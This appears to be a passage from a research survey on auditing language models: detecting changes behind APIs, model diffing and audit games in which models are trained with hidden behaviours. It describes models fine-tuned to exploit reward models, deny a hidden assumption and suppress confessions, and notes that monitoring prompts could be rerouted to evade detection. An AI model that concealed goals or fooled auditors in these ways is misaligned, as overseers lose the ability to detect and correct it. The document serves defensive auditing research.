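A model gives every possible token a probability before it picks one. The chosen token reveals little about these probabilities, since a token whose probability rises from 30% to 31% appears almost as often as before. Some endpoints also return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses them to test whether a model has changed.

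The method repeatedly sends the single letter "x" to both endpoints and requests one token in reply. For each candidate token, it averages the log-probability at each endpoint and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. It then averages these differences over all the tokens and uses a permutation test to compute a p-value. A statistical test is needed because log-probabilities fluctuate with server load and hardware even when the model stays the same. One letter is enough of a prompt because fine-tuning typically adjusts all of a model's weights, which shifts its probabilities even on unrelated prompts.

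Chauvin and colleagues also built TinyChange, a benchmark of small, known changes. It contains 58 variants of each of five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Some variants were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one ordinary conversation per step. Others had random noise added to their weights or a share of their weights removed (*pruning*). Like Kaplan's medical-advice copies, these variants are minimal contrasts, but they vary in the amount of change instead of the share of harmful data.

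The researchers compared methods by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the probability that a changed model gets a higher test statistic than an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1 prices.

| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
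| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so it isn't certain that log-probability tracking is more accurate overall than the algebra questions, but it is over 2,000 times cheaper. Its advantage was clearest for small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 when pruning had removed about 0.1% of the weights, while the algebra questions needed about 6% of them removed and Model Equality Testing needed half.

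All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with *LoRA*, a kind of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a few small added matrices and leaving the original weights alone. On the smallest Qwen model, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. This is partly because TinyChange uses a learning rate, which controls the size of each step, of one millionth. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (Arbabi and Kerschbaum, 2026) used LoRA with a rate 200 times higher, and the model's answers had visibly shifted after one pass through the training data. A tester who builds a minimal contrast with LoRA should therefore check how far the weights have moved before concluding that a test is at fault for missing the change.

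### Border inputs

Log-probability tracking has limited use because only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that resells access to hundreds of models, returned log-probabilities when asked. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs only the model's output text. It uses *border inputs*, which are prompts for which the two most likely next tokens have almost the same probability.

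Suppose only two tokens are in contention, and the model's internal score for the first exceeds its score for the second by *g*. The probability of the first is

1 / (1 + e^(−*g*/*T*))

where *T* is the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the choice is. At a tie, *g* is zero and the probability is 50%. If an update raises *g* to 0.01, the probability at a temperature of 1 becomes 50.25%, and detecting that would take over 600,000 replies from each version. At a temperature of 0.001 it becomes 99.995%, so a handful of replies is enough. For an ordinary prompt, where one token is well ahead, a low temperature has the opposite effect, because the model gives the same token before and after the update.

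To find border inputs, the researchers send many very short prompts three times each at a temperature of zero and keep those that draw more than one answer. Rounding and server fluctuations make exact ties fairly common, though in theory they should almost never happen. The researchers found at least one border input on 73% to 78% of 131 commercial endpoints, depending on how hard they searched. They then collect 50 reference answers to each of five border inputs, and every later check takes only three answers per input.

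On an extended TinyChange with nine models, this method reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year, and an AUC of 0.87 when detecting a single step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing reached 0.88 for $67 a year when it also ran at a temperature of zero, which suggests that its poor result in the earlier comparison was partly due to the temperature. Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. One of these changes matched an entry in Together AI's public changelog, a switch from a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different one with 14 billion.

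### Real differences that have nothing to do with alignment

A test that can detect one training step will also detect many harmless changes. It would probably flag Kaplan's copy trained on correct medical advice as well as the copy trained on harmful advice. A developer who has just updated a model already knows it has changed, so they would learn nothing new from a positive result.

Hardware changes can also trigger these tests. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that collects 800 very short replies from an endpoint every few hours and compares their embeddings with an earlier set. When the monitor flagged an endpoint run by Parasail, the company explained that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. At another company, DeepInfra, nearly every check of one model set off the alarm, while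 no check of the developer's own endpoint for the same model did. A monitor has no steady baseline for an endpoint that is always unstable, so an alarm there is weak evidence that the model has been replaced.

Different settings also cause unwanted alarms. Companies that serve the same model choose different temperatures, repetition penalties and system prompts, often without documenting them. An auditor who only wants to know whether the model is the right one has to allow for all these legitimate configurations, which reduces the test's statistical power. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, measured this loss with a simulated endpoint that secretly answered 10% of 200 requests with a different model. After allowing for 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, Model Equality Testing had no power to detect the substitution. Neither did the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with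 a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), which compares replies with those from a trusted local copy.

TokenRhythm's own method did better because changing a setting shifts all the answers together, while a substitute model adds individual answers that are improbable under the claimed model. The method adjusts for the general shift and counts the improbable answers that remain. Its power against the main substitutes ranged from 33% to 100%, and its false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints. But it also needs a local copy of the claimed model, and with default settings it completely missed an older version of Qwen served from the developer's own platform.

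A test can have a high detection rate and still raise too many false alarms. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask a model to pick from short lists of options, such as letters, numbers or colours, and compare how often it picks each one. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. For four models they examined closely, more than 99.5% of the test's decisions were correct. But 15 of every 16 comparisons involved a substituted model, so a test that always raised the alarm would have scored almost 94%. A score of 99.5% is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate of 8%. The separate same-model comparisons are more reassuring, with average p-values of about 0.5 to 0.6, roughly what chance would give. The test could still raise an alarm if an endpoint's configuration changed but its model did not.

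Arbabi and Kerschbaum's audit shows how a real difference between models can be mistaken for a difference in alignment. They tested whether companies had trained models to follow the company's own line on sensitive topics, using embeddings to measure how far each of eight models' answers were from the other models' answers. On 100 questions about China, only the version of DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own service stood out. But on 100 control questions about American politics, where they expected no such policy, the test flagged Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p ≈ 0.00000004) and Meta's chatbot (p ≈ 0.0002).

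The researchers attribute these two results to style. They had two language models grade the same answers for evasiveness, refusal and slanted framing, and neither set of grades showed a significant deviation in any of the eight models. This supports their explanation, but the grading was less sensitive than the embedding test because it used the median difference across questions. A model that evaded 40 of the 100 questions while the others answered them all would still have had a median difference of zero. So although the embedding result is not evidence of a political policy, the grading cannot rule out a narrow one.

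A tester who cares about one behaviour can instead apply a two-sample test to scores for that behaviour. In *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) score every answer for toxicity and set a tolerance for how much the scores may change. Their test works like a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets on how the two models' scores will differ. If the difference is within the tolerance, no betting strategy makes a profit on average. The test reports a change when the money reaches 20 units, which keeps the false-alarm rate to at most 5% no matter when the tester stops.

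Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five groups of unrelated tasks, and its toxicity rose each time. When they set the test's tolerance to match the effect of changing only the model's sampling settings, it detected all five changes. With a tolerance wide enough to allow those changes, it usually reported none. This kind of test is much closer to what an alignment tester needs, but it again requires a good scorer.

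### When to use such a test

A company that depends on someone else's model can use the check as a first screen, running it every hour for a few dollars a year or less and doing a full alignment evaluation when it flags a change. It should still run the full evaluation on a regular schedule. Richter and colleagues warn that even their test can miss a *backdoor*, misbehaviour that appears only after a particular trigger. A reply to the letter "x" is no more likely to reveal one. A dishonest provider could also recognise the monitoring prompts and send only those to the original model.

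Because the tests react to almost any change, they are also useful for checking that two supposedly identical models are identical, as a null test or a comparison across servers assumes. If the log-probabilities show no difference, an unnoticed change of software or settings is a less likely explanation for a gap in alignment scores. The tester should also run the test on a slightly altered copy, such as one with a single step of fine-tuning, to show that it could have detected a difference.

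A tester who controls both servers can run a stricter check by giving them the same random seed, so that both should choose the same tokens. In *DiFR* (2025), more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The check used the remaining mismatches to detect compression to 8-bit numbers within a few thousand tokens, which the rank-based test could not reliably detect.

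## Finding out what differs between two models

A two-sample test can show that an update changed a model, but it reveals little about what changed. An alignment score can show a particular change, but only if the tester thought to measure it. None of the tests that could have delayed OpenAI's GPT-4o update measured sycophancy. *Model diffing* is the search for differences that nobody has named in advance. The name comes from software engineering, where a "diff" tool lists the lines that changed between two versions of a program. Anthropic's *A "diff" tool for AI* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who reviews the 50 lines that changed instead of auditing a million.

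Researchers look for differences between two models by comparing their outputs or their internal activations as they process text. A list of changed weights would not help, because fine-tuning typically adjusts all of them and a single weight means little by itself. Comparing outputs or activations produces hypotheses, such as "the new version gives more harmful advice", and researchers still have to check each one.

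### Comparing paired answers

In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared two methods that need only the models' answers. They collected one answer from each model to each of 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

In one method, another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reads each pair of answers and lists differences such as "Model A is more verbose". A program replaces the models' names with a placeholder, so that "A is more verbose" and "B is more verbose" count as the same kind of difference. It then turns the descriptions into embeddings and groups similar ones into clusters, and Gemini summarises each cluster as a single hypothesis. The hypothesis names whichever model most of the cluster's differences pointed to. If fewer than 65% of the differences pointed to that model, the program discards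 the cluster.

The other method uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that breaks down a language model's internal numbers into *features*, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a style of formatting. The researchers fed both models' answers to a third model, Llama 3.3 70B, for which a sparse autoencoder already existed. They counted how many of each model's answers activated each feature, picked the features whose counts differed most between the two models, and had Gemini describe them.

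Both methods can produce hypotheses even when there is nothing to find. If two models are identical, each difference in a cluster is equally likely to point to either one. A cluster of 20 differences will then pass the 65% threshold about a quarter of the time. Kempf and colleagues therefore tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. A judge, again Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw the hypothesis and the two answers in random order, without knowing which model the hypothesis named. It picked the answer that showed more of the behaviour, or neither. From these verdicts the researchers calculated

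frequency = (prompts on which the judge picked an answer) / (all prompts)

accuracy = (prompts on which it picked the model that the hypothesis named) / (prompts on which it picked an answer)

Earlier work combined frequency and accuracy into one score, equivalent to frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1). Kempf and colleagues point out that this score can fail to distinguish a rare, reliable behaviour from a common, unreliable one. A behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model scores 0.10, as does one that appears on every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. On 500 prompts, the judge's verdicts would split 50 to 0 for the rare behaviour and 275 to 225 for the common one. McNemar's test statistic would be 50 for the rare behaviour and 5 for the common one, so the rare one is much stronger evidence that the models differ.

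Two comparisons involved a *planted behaviour*, a tendency that researchers train or prompt into a model so that they know what a tester should find. The third was between two real versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The table gives some hypotheses from the method that uses a language model.

| Model, compared with | Reported difference | Frequency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen trained on risky financial advice, with the original | Gives harmful advice | 3.4% | 100% |
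| Qwen trained on risky financial advice, with the original | Gives shorter answers | 82.6% | 94.2% |
| Gemma trained to assume a female user, with the original | Gives shorter answers | 83.0% | 97.3% |
| Gemma trained to assume a female user, with the original | Repeats itself | 13.6% | 94.1% |
| Gemma trained to assume a female user, with the original | States false information | 26.5% | 72.0% |
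| Preview version of Gemini, with the stable version | Uses tables | 11.4% | 96.5% |
| Preview version of Gemini, with the stable version | Uses headings and distinct sections | 87.4% | 70.0% |

The judge saw harmful advice on only 17 of the 500 prompts (3.4%), but it came from the fine-tuned Qwen every time. The frequency depends partly on how broadly the hypothesis is worded. The sparse autoencoder led to a broader hypothesis, covering advice that is counter-intuitive, potentially harmful or against common practice. It had a frequency of 17.2% and an accuracy of 96.5%.

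No one had planted a difference in the Gemini models, so the researchers checked the main findings by counting. The share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share with typeset equations from 5.2% to 11.1%. Kempf and colleagues say these changes were previously undocumented. But hypotheses about Gemini were less accurate on average, at 63% for the language-model method and 72% for the sparse autoencoder, while both methods scored above 87% on the planted behaviours. The researchers suggest that the two Gemini versions differ more subtly, which would make it harder to tell which one shows a behaviour more.

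The two methods performed about equally well but described differences at different levels. For the same change in Gemini, the language-model method identified the preview's use of tables to organise information, while the sparse autoencoder method identified an increase in "pipe" and hyphen characters, which are used to draw tables. Kempf and colleagues also compared the probabilities that the two Gemini versions gave to each token. They had both versions continue from the points where the probabilities differed most, but mostly found differences in formatting and wording.

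Probabilities can also reveal differences between models whose average performance is the same. In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) ran pairs of models over about 80 million words of existing text and recorded the probability each model gave to each word. They trained a sparse autoencoder on these probabilities and an embedding of each word in context to find groups of words that one model predicted better. Llama 2 7B and OLMo 2 7B predicted the text almost equally well overall, with perplexities (a measure of prediction error) of 9.86 and 9.80, but the method still found differences in how well they predicted particular formatting and grammatical constructions. A tester would need another step to find out whether the models' answers differ in ways that matter for alignment.

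### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts may never reveal a difference that appears only in unusual conversations. Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes an agent, a language model that writes its own prompts and follows up on the replies. Each run starts from one of 50 ordinary requests, such as writing a haiku or removing a wine stain. Over up to ten rounds, the agent can send any prompts and get up to five replies to each prompt from both models. Its instructions are to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and to report what differs and when.

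The agents found plausible differences between released models. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused requests about weapons or violence, while Gemini 3 Pro did so only if the user mentioned self-harm. In short stories about a brave firefighter or some other professional, Gemini 3 Flash kept calling the hero Elias Thorne. Google DeepMind reports that such findings held up in spot checks. It had another model pick out the most interesting findings, so these examples are not typical.

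To measure false alarms, the researchers gave the agents two identical models. This test is hard for an agent that can look at anything, because some features will differ by chance. Suppose two identical models each use bullet points half the time. On about one prompt in 500, all five replies from one model will have bullet points and none from the other will. An agent that checks 20 such features on 25 prompts makes 500 comparisons, so it should see about one perfect split by chance. It therefore has to repeat the comparison on new prompts before reporting a difference. Google DeepMind found a generally low false-alarm rate and expects that using separate agents to propose and check hypotheses would reduce it substantially.

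The researchers then planted differences through the system prompt. Each difference had a *trigger* and a behaviour, such as replying in French whenever the user's prompt was under 30 words. They used *conditional instructions* because an ordinary system prompt can change a model's replies even when the trigger is absent. Another model checked each user prompt for the trigger, and the program added the instruction only if the trigger was present. On all other prompts, the two models were identical.

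An agent could score half a point for the trigger and half for the behaviour, or a quarter for a correct but narrower description of either. One agent earned full marks for reporting that a model answered English prompts in French if they were up to about 175 characters long, but in English if they were longer than about 180. The agents were much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. Google DeepMind cautions that this may only reflect the triggers and behaviours it chose. But identifying a trigger does take more evidence, because after a few French replies reveal the behaviour, the agent still has to separate the trigger from everything else those prompts have in common.

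A tester needs to know the full conditions that trigger a change in behavior. If an agent correctly reports "more harmful advice" but not when it occurs, the tester cannot write suitable test items or estimate how many users the change affects.

Comparing two models also worked better than auditing one when the change was subtle. To test this, the researchers rewrote some of a model's replies to be about 10% longer, to use the opposite convention for mathematical notation, or to indent Python code differently. Agents with access to both models almost always scored higher than agents that saw only the altered one. In one case, the altered model indented code differently when a prompt mentioned an animal. An agent that could compare the models noticed that one indented by four spaces and the other by two, although it missed the trigger. Indenting by two spaces is normal, so it stands out only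 beside a model that uses four. An agent with only the altered model reported instead that the model named every dog and cat in its stories Barnaby, but it couldn't tell whether this behaviour was new without seeing the original model.

### The missed assumption about gender

Both studies also looked for a planted behaviour in the same Gemma model, and both missed it. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B on questions whose answers all suited a female user, and trained it to deny knowing the user's gender. The training worked. On two-choice questions where the right answer depended on gender, the fine-tuned model did about as well as the original did when the prompt stated the user's gender.

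Neither of Kempf and colleagues' methods revealed the assumption. Both showed that the fine-tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. Google DeepMind's agents reported similar differences: brief single-paragraph answers with little formatting, no reminders that the model was an AI and could not give medical advice, and code without the usual layout even when the user asked for it. These differences appear to be real, but they are side effects of the training.

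The methods may have failed, or the two models may have barely differed on the prompts used. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model assumed a female user when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. They then had another model rate how likely each of their 1,000 WildChat prompts was to bring out the assumption, and only 57 seemed suitable. They collected 200 new answers to each of those 57 prompts from each model. Fewer than 7% of either model's answers assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger set of 513 suitable prompts gave a similar result.

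At a rate of 7%, the 57 prompts would produce about four such answers among the 1,000 available to each method, and the original model would produce about as many, so no analysis of those answers could have recovered the assumption. The judge was also unreliable on this question. Two answers about packing for Morocco both advised modest clothing "especially for women", but it labeled only one as assuming a female user.

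Kempf and colleagues conclude that methods without access to a model's internals cannot find a behaviour that does not appear in its answers. They add that prompts chosen to bring out assumptions about gender might still have revealed this one. This explains their own result but does not fully explain Google DeepMind's, because its agents could have asked about wedding clothes and apparently never did so in a way that exposed the assumption.

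Google DeepMind prefers the other explanation, that the planted model was at fault. Fine-tuning had changed much more than the assumption about gender, and some of the other changes were easier to notice. The agents' instructions made this worse, because an agent was supposed to stop once it had confirmed a difference, and nearly any prompt would have shown it that one model wrote much shorter answers. Running the agent again from another starting prompt would probably have led it to the same difference.

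The experiment supports Google DeepMind's reading when treated as a measurement of resolution. The models' answers also differed in length, formatting and accuracy, so the result doesn't show how small a difference the agents could find in a cleaner pair. But it is still a warning about how they would perform on a real update. OpenAI's GPT-4o update combined several changes, and a developer whose new model also writes shorter answers needs a method that can find differences beyond length. A simple improvement would be to tell each new agent what earlier ones found and ask it to find something else.

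Neither study used a matched control, which would have removed many of the side effects. Cywiński and colleagues mixed their training examples with at least ten times as many unrelated conversations from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. Alpaca's answers tend to be short, so they may have taught the model to be brief. A reader commenting on Google DeepMind's post suggested instead that the brevity came from the gender examples, which were also short and plain. A copy of Gemma trained on the same Alpaca data and on similar questions with gender-neutral answers would probably have picked up the same style, leaving the assumption about gender as the main difference between that copy and the planted model.

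The comment also suggests a way to make a cleaner planted model. The researchers could put "the user is female" in the original model's system prompt, collect its answers to many different questions, and then fine-tune it on those answers with the system prompt removed. Because the model would be learning from its own writing, its style should change little. Google DeepMind similarly proposes using diffing agents while building a planted model, to find and remove side effects.

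Like the Gemma model, the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice showed large side effects. Its answers averaged 68 tokens, compared with 496 for the original Qwen model. A classifier that looked only at length could have distinguished the trained Qwen model from the original without detecting any bad advice.

### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

A tester with both models' weights can look for differences that rarely show up in their answers. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text. They recorded the *activations*, or internal numbers, from a middle layer of each model at each of the first five tokens. At each position, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the differences over all the texts.

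The text was unrelated to the fine-tuning, but the average difference revealed what the fine-tuning was about. The researchers converted the difference into the tokens it most resembled. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". They also used *steering*, which means adding numbers to a model's activations while it writes. When they added a multiple of the difference and asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks and doubling one's return.

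They then gave these readings to an agent and asked it to work out what each of 33 models had been trained to do. It identified at least the broad aim for 91% of them with five questions to the models, and for 82% with no questions. The best agent without the readings identified 39%, even though it could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can predict the examples better by leaning towards baking whatever the input. To test this, they took the direction of the average difference between the two models' activations and, along that direction, replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's. This made all three models they tried worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two of them better at predicting ordinary text. In the third, a small Gemma model, replacing activations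 along other directions was also disruptive, so the effect on ordinary text was unclear.

This makes many planted models unrealistically easy for internal methods. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that turns a text predictor into a chatbot left little or no readable trace. When Minder and colleagues added unrelated text to the training data, the trace shrank sharply, even with one unrelated document for every ten on the topic. With equal amounts of each, no agent reliably identified the broad aim. The added text also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in a small Llama model, so a tester who dilutes the data should check that the behaviour remains.

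Which method succeeds can also depend on how the behaviour was planted. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* used models with planted behaviours from the AuditBench benchmark to test a method that keeps only the strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. The method worked much better than earlier methods on models trained on synthetic documents, but hardly better than the baseline on models trained on example conversations.

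Cywiński and colleagues diluted their training data because of Minder and colleagues' results. In an earlier version without the Alpaca conversations, the gender model and the secret-word models, which were trained to hint at a word without saying it, had learned activation patterns biased towards their secrets. This had made internal methods unrealistically effective on the secret-word models. If Alpaca's short answers did change the gender model's style, then diluting the data to make the planted behaviour more realistic for internal methods also made it harder to find from the answers.

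Kempf and colleagues suggest that a method with internal access might have found the assumption. Results from the diluted model partly support this. When it denied knowing the user's gender, its activations still contained signs of a female user, and giving these signs to a second model helped that model guess the gender. But the second model was told that the secret was a gender, and it had only two options. Cywiński and colleagues got better results without internal access. They wrote the start of a revealing reply and had the model under test complete it, which worked over 90% of the time. Neither result shows that someone with no idea what to look for would have found the assumption.

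### Comparing features across models

An average difference works well when a model has one dominant change. To separate several changes, researchers can look for individual features that differ. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the original model, then fine-tuned the autoencoder as well as the model and observed how the autoencoder's features changed.

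A *crosscoder* is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations with a single list of features, but gives each feature a separate direction in each model. If the direction's length is close to zero in one model, the feature belongs almost entirely to the other. The crosscoder is trained to reconstruct both models' activations accurately, so it tends to learn features that are useful for both and miss those that only one model has. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model are often hard to interpret. These features tend to be active much of the time and to combine several meanings.

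Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, addressed this by dividing the list of features into three parts, one for each model and one shared by both. Anthropic's diff tool uses this method. The method can compare models with different internal designs, whose activations can't be subtracted directly. In a simulation with known answers, it found more of the features unique to one model than older crosscoders did, but it usually also raised more false alarms.

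The researchers compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. In Qwen, they found a feature linked to the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, but it answered more truthfully when they suppressed the feature and wrote propaganda when they amplified it. In GPT-OSS, they found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Earlier research had led them to expect political features but not the copyright feature, so the copyright feature is better evidence that the tool can find differences nobody is looking for.

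Most of the features the tool assigns to one model do not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. Anthropic says that one comparison can produce thousands of candidates, and recommends the tool for screening. The results also depend on how the crosscoder was trained. In five training runs, Jiralerspong and Bricken found the Communist Party feature every time and a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama four times. Narrower features, such as one about Taiwan's sovereignty, appeared in only two or three runs, so a tester who trains only one crosscoder may miss a real difference.

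Anthropic suggests that the tool might have flagged the sycophancy in GPT-4o's update. That is possible, but its successes so far have been with unrelated models. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that in preliminary experiments the tool could struggle to compare a model with its own fine-tuned version, a comparison much closer to the one a developer makes before releasing an update.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the crosscoder for such close pairs. A small change accounts for little of an ordinary crosscoder's total reconstruction error, so representing it barely reduces that error. The researchers added a penalty for errors in predicting the difference between the two models' activations, and let only features outside the shared part of the list contribute to that prediction. They also had each model answer 100,000 prompts and ran both models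 on all the answers, which reveals differences that are hard to see on ordinary text.

The new method found at least one feature connected to the planted behaviour in all ten models with such a behaviour, while the best older crosscoder did so in six. Kassem and colleagues confirmed the connection by steering and by reading the texts that activated the feature most strongly. But all ten models were narrowly fine-tuned in the ways Minder and colleagues had studied, so they may have been unusually easy. The method also normally used some of the fine-tuning data, although leaving it out made little difference.

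For a null test, the researchers compared Llama 3.1 8B with an identical copy. If a feature is equally strong in both models, each model has half of its combined length. Every feature outside the shared part had between 49.2% and 50.6% of its combined length in one of the copies, and the researchers could not confirm that any of these features affected behaviour. But identical copies are an easy null test for a method that reads activations, because they produce the same numbers from the same text. A harder test would be to compare two copies fine-tuned on the same harmless data with different seeds. A change of seed alone shifted some of Kaplan's internal readings, and a diffing tool could report that kind of variation as a change in what the model had learned.

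## Auditing models with planted behaviours

Model diffing requires both the original model and the new one. An outside auditor may have only the new one and still have to decide whether anything is wrong with it. Researchers run *audit games* to test how well auditors do this. One team trains a model to have a concerning behaviour, and another team, which doesn't know what the behaviour is, investigates the model and reports what it finds. The first team can grade the report because it knows what behaviour it trained.

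Marks and colleagues introduced the auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in *reward models*, the automatic scorers that stand in for human raters during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered this objective, but a fourth team that could only send the model messages did not.

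Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* points out that people cannot replay a game once they know the answer, and that expert auditors are too scarce for statistically meaningful results. Anthropic therefore had AI agents play the game instead. A single agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs, and a system that combined the findings of many agents found it in 42%. Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so they might do worse on a new one. A game with only one model also tests auditors on just one planted behaviour at one strength.

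### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for such games. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, and each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some always flatter the user, for example, while others invent citations about AI safety or subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers planted every behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that showed the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones, and the others on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them further. The first was fine-tuning on conversations from which another model had removed the confessions. The second, KTO, also used the original confessions as examples of what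 not to say, and suppressed confessions more effectively.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens and then made ten guesses about the behaviour. A run succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct. Each tool had 896 runs, 16 on every model.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The best tool, text completion, raised this to 58.0%. It has the audited model continue raw text outside the chat format, while a helper model writes up to 100 openings at a time. Of the next two tools, also with helpers, one has the audited model write the user's side of a conversation (53.2%), and the other starts a reply for the model to finish (51.6%). Without the helper, all three tools did about as well as chat alone, partly because the agent used them badly. It never tried text completion in two thirds of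 the runs where it was available.

### How much depends on the planted model

The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the milder confession training and 82.6% of runs on those with KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so it must have succeeded in only about 31% of runs on transcript-trained models. The auditor, the tool and the 14 behaviours were the same for both groups, so the gap of more than 50 points comes from how the researchers planted the behaviours.

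This is likely because document-trained models learned about PRISM-4 from text, and text completion leads them to write more of it. Other tools can also bring out training data. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The agent rarely discovered this by chatting, but when the tool had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this up and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 runs on two of the models. A model that picked up the same favouritism by accident might not have any such users in its training data, and the tool might then find nothing.

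Planting a behaviour can also have side effects, as it did in the Gemma model trained to assume a female user. In the first version of AuditBench, a data error taught the KTO models to write the user's next message after their own reply. The fault appeared in 20.3% of the audit transcripts that Sheshadri and colleagues sampled, almost all of them from KTO models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. If the game had included clean models, an auditor could have identified many of the altered ones by this fault alone.

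Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, rebuilt four of the AuditBench behaviours and found that training on invented documents also made the models more willing to believe in other things that don't exist. On one measure, Qwen3-14B's belief that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real rose from 3% to 53% after the usual document training. The researchers reduced this to 18% by training the version of the model from before its chat training and adding the resulting weight changes to the finished model. On Llama, however, this also made the planted behaviour much weaker, and the models therefore less useful as tests, until they had gone through the concealment training.

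### Two tools with nearly the same success rate

The second and third tools have similar success rates, 53.2% and 51.6%. If all 896 runs per tool were independent, the standard error of the 1.6-point gap would be about 2.4 points, so the data don't show which tool is better. Detecting a gap of that size could require up to about 15,000 runs per tool, and the result would apply only to these 56 models.

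A tester needs to test more behaviours to claim that one tool is better for auditing in general, because tools have different strengths. With summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that puts models through prepared scenarios, the agent identified a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 using chat alone. But it identified excessive concern for animals in only 37 of 64 runs with the summaries, compared with 60 using chat alone.

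The second and third tools work in similar ways, so the gap between them may vary less across behaviours. If its standard deviation is 10 points, the minimum detectable effect with 14 behaviours is about 7.5 points (2.8 × 10/√14), and detecting a gap of 1.6 points would take about 300 behaviours. Extra runs on the existing models cannot replace additional behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues also refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models and included those models in the results, which may favour the tools they refined most.

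### Hits, false alarms and d′

All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and the agent was told to identify it. The success rate is therefore a *hit rate*, the share of altered models in which the agent finds the planted behaviour. As with the scorers that checked faulty software diagrams, a hit rate alone cannot establish resolution. That also requires a false-alarm rate, which can only be measured on clean models.

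Allowing ten guesses adds to the problem, since nine can be wrong without penalty. An auditor that had memorised the list of 14 behaviours could name ten at random and be right 71% of the time without examining the model, which would beat every tool in the study. The list is now public, so it may be in future auditors' training data.

The *sensitivity index*, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", combines hits and false alarms. Imagine that an audit boils down to a single number, the strength of the evidence that something is wrong. Across clean models this number follows a bell curve, and across altered models it follows a curve of the same width, centred further to the right. The auditor raises an alarm whenever the number passes some threshold. The distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations, is

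d′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

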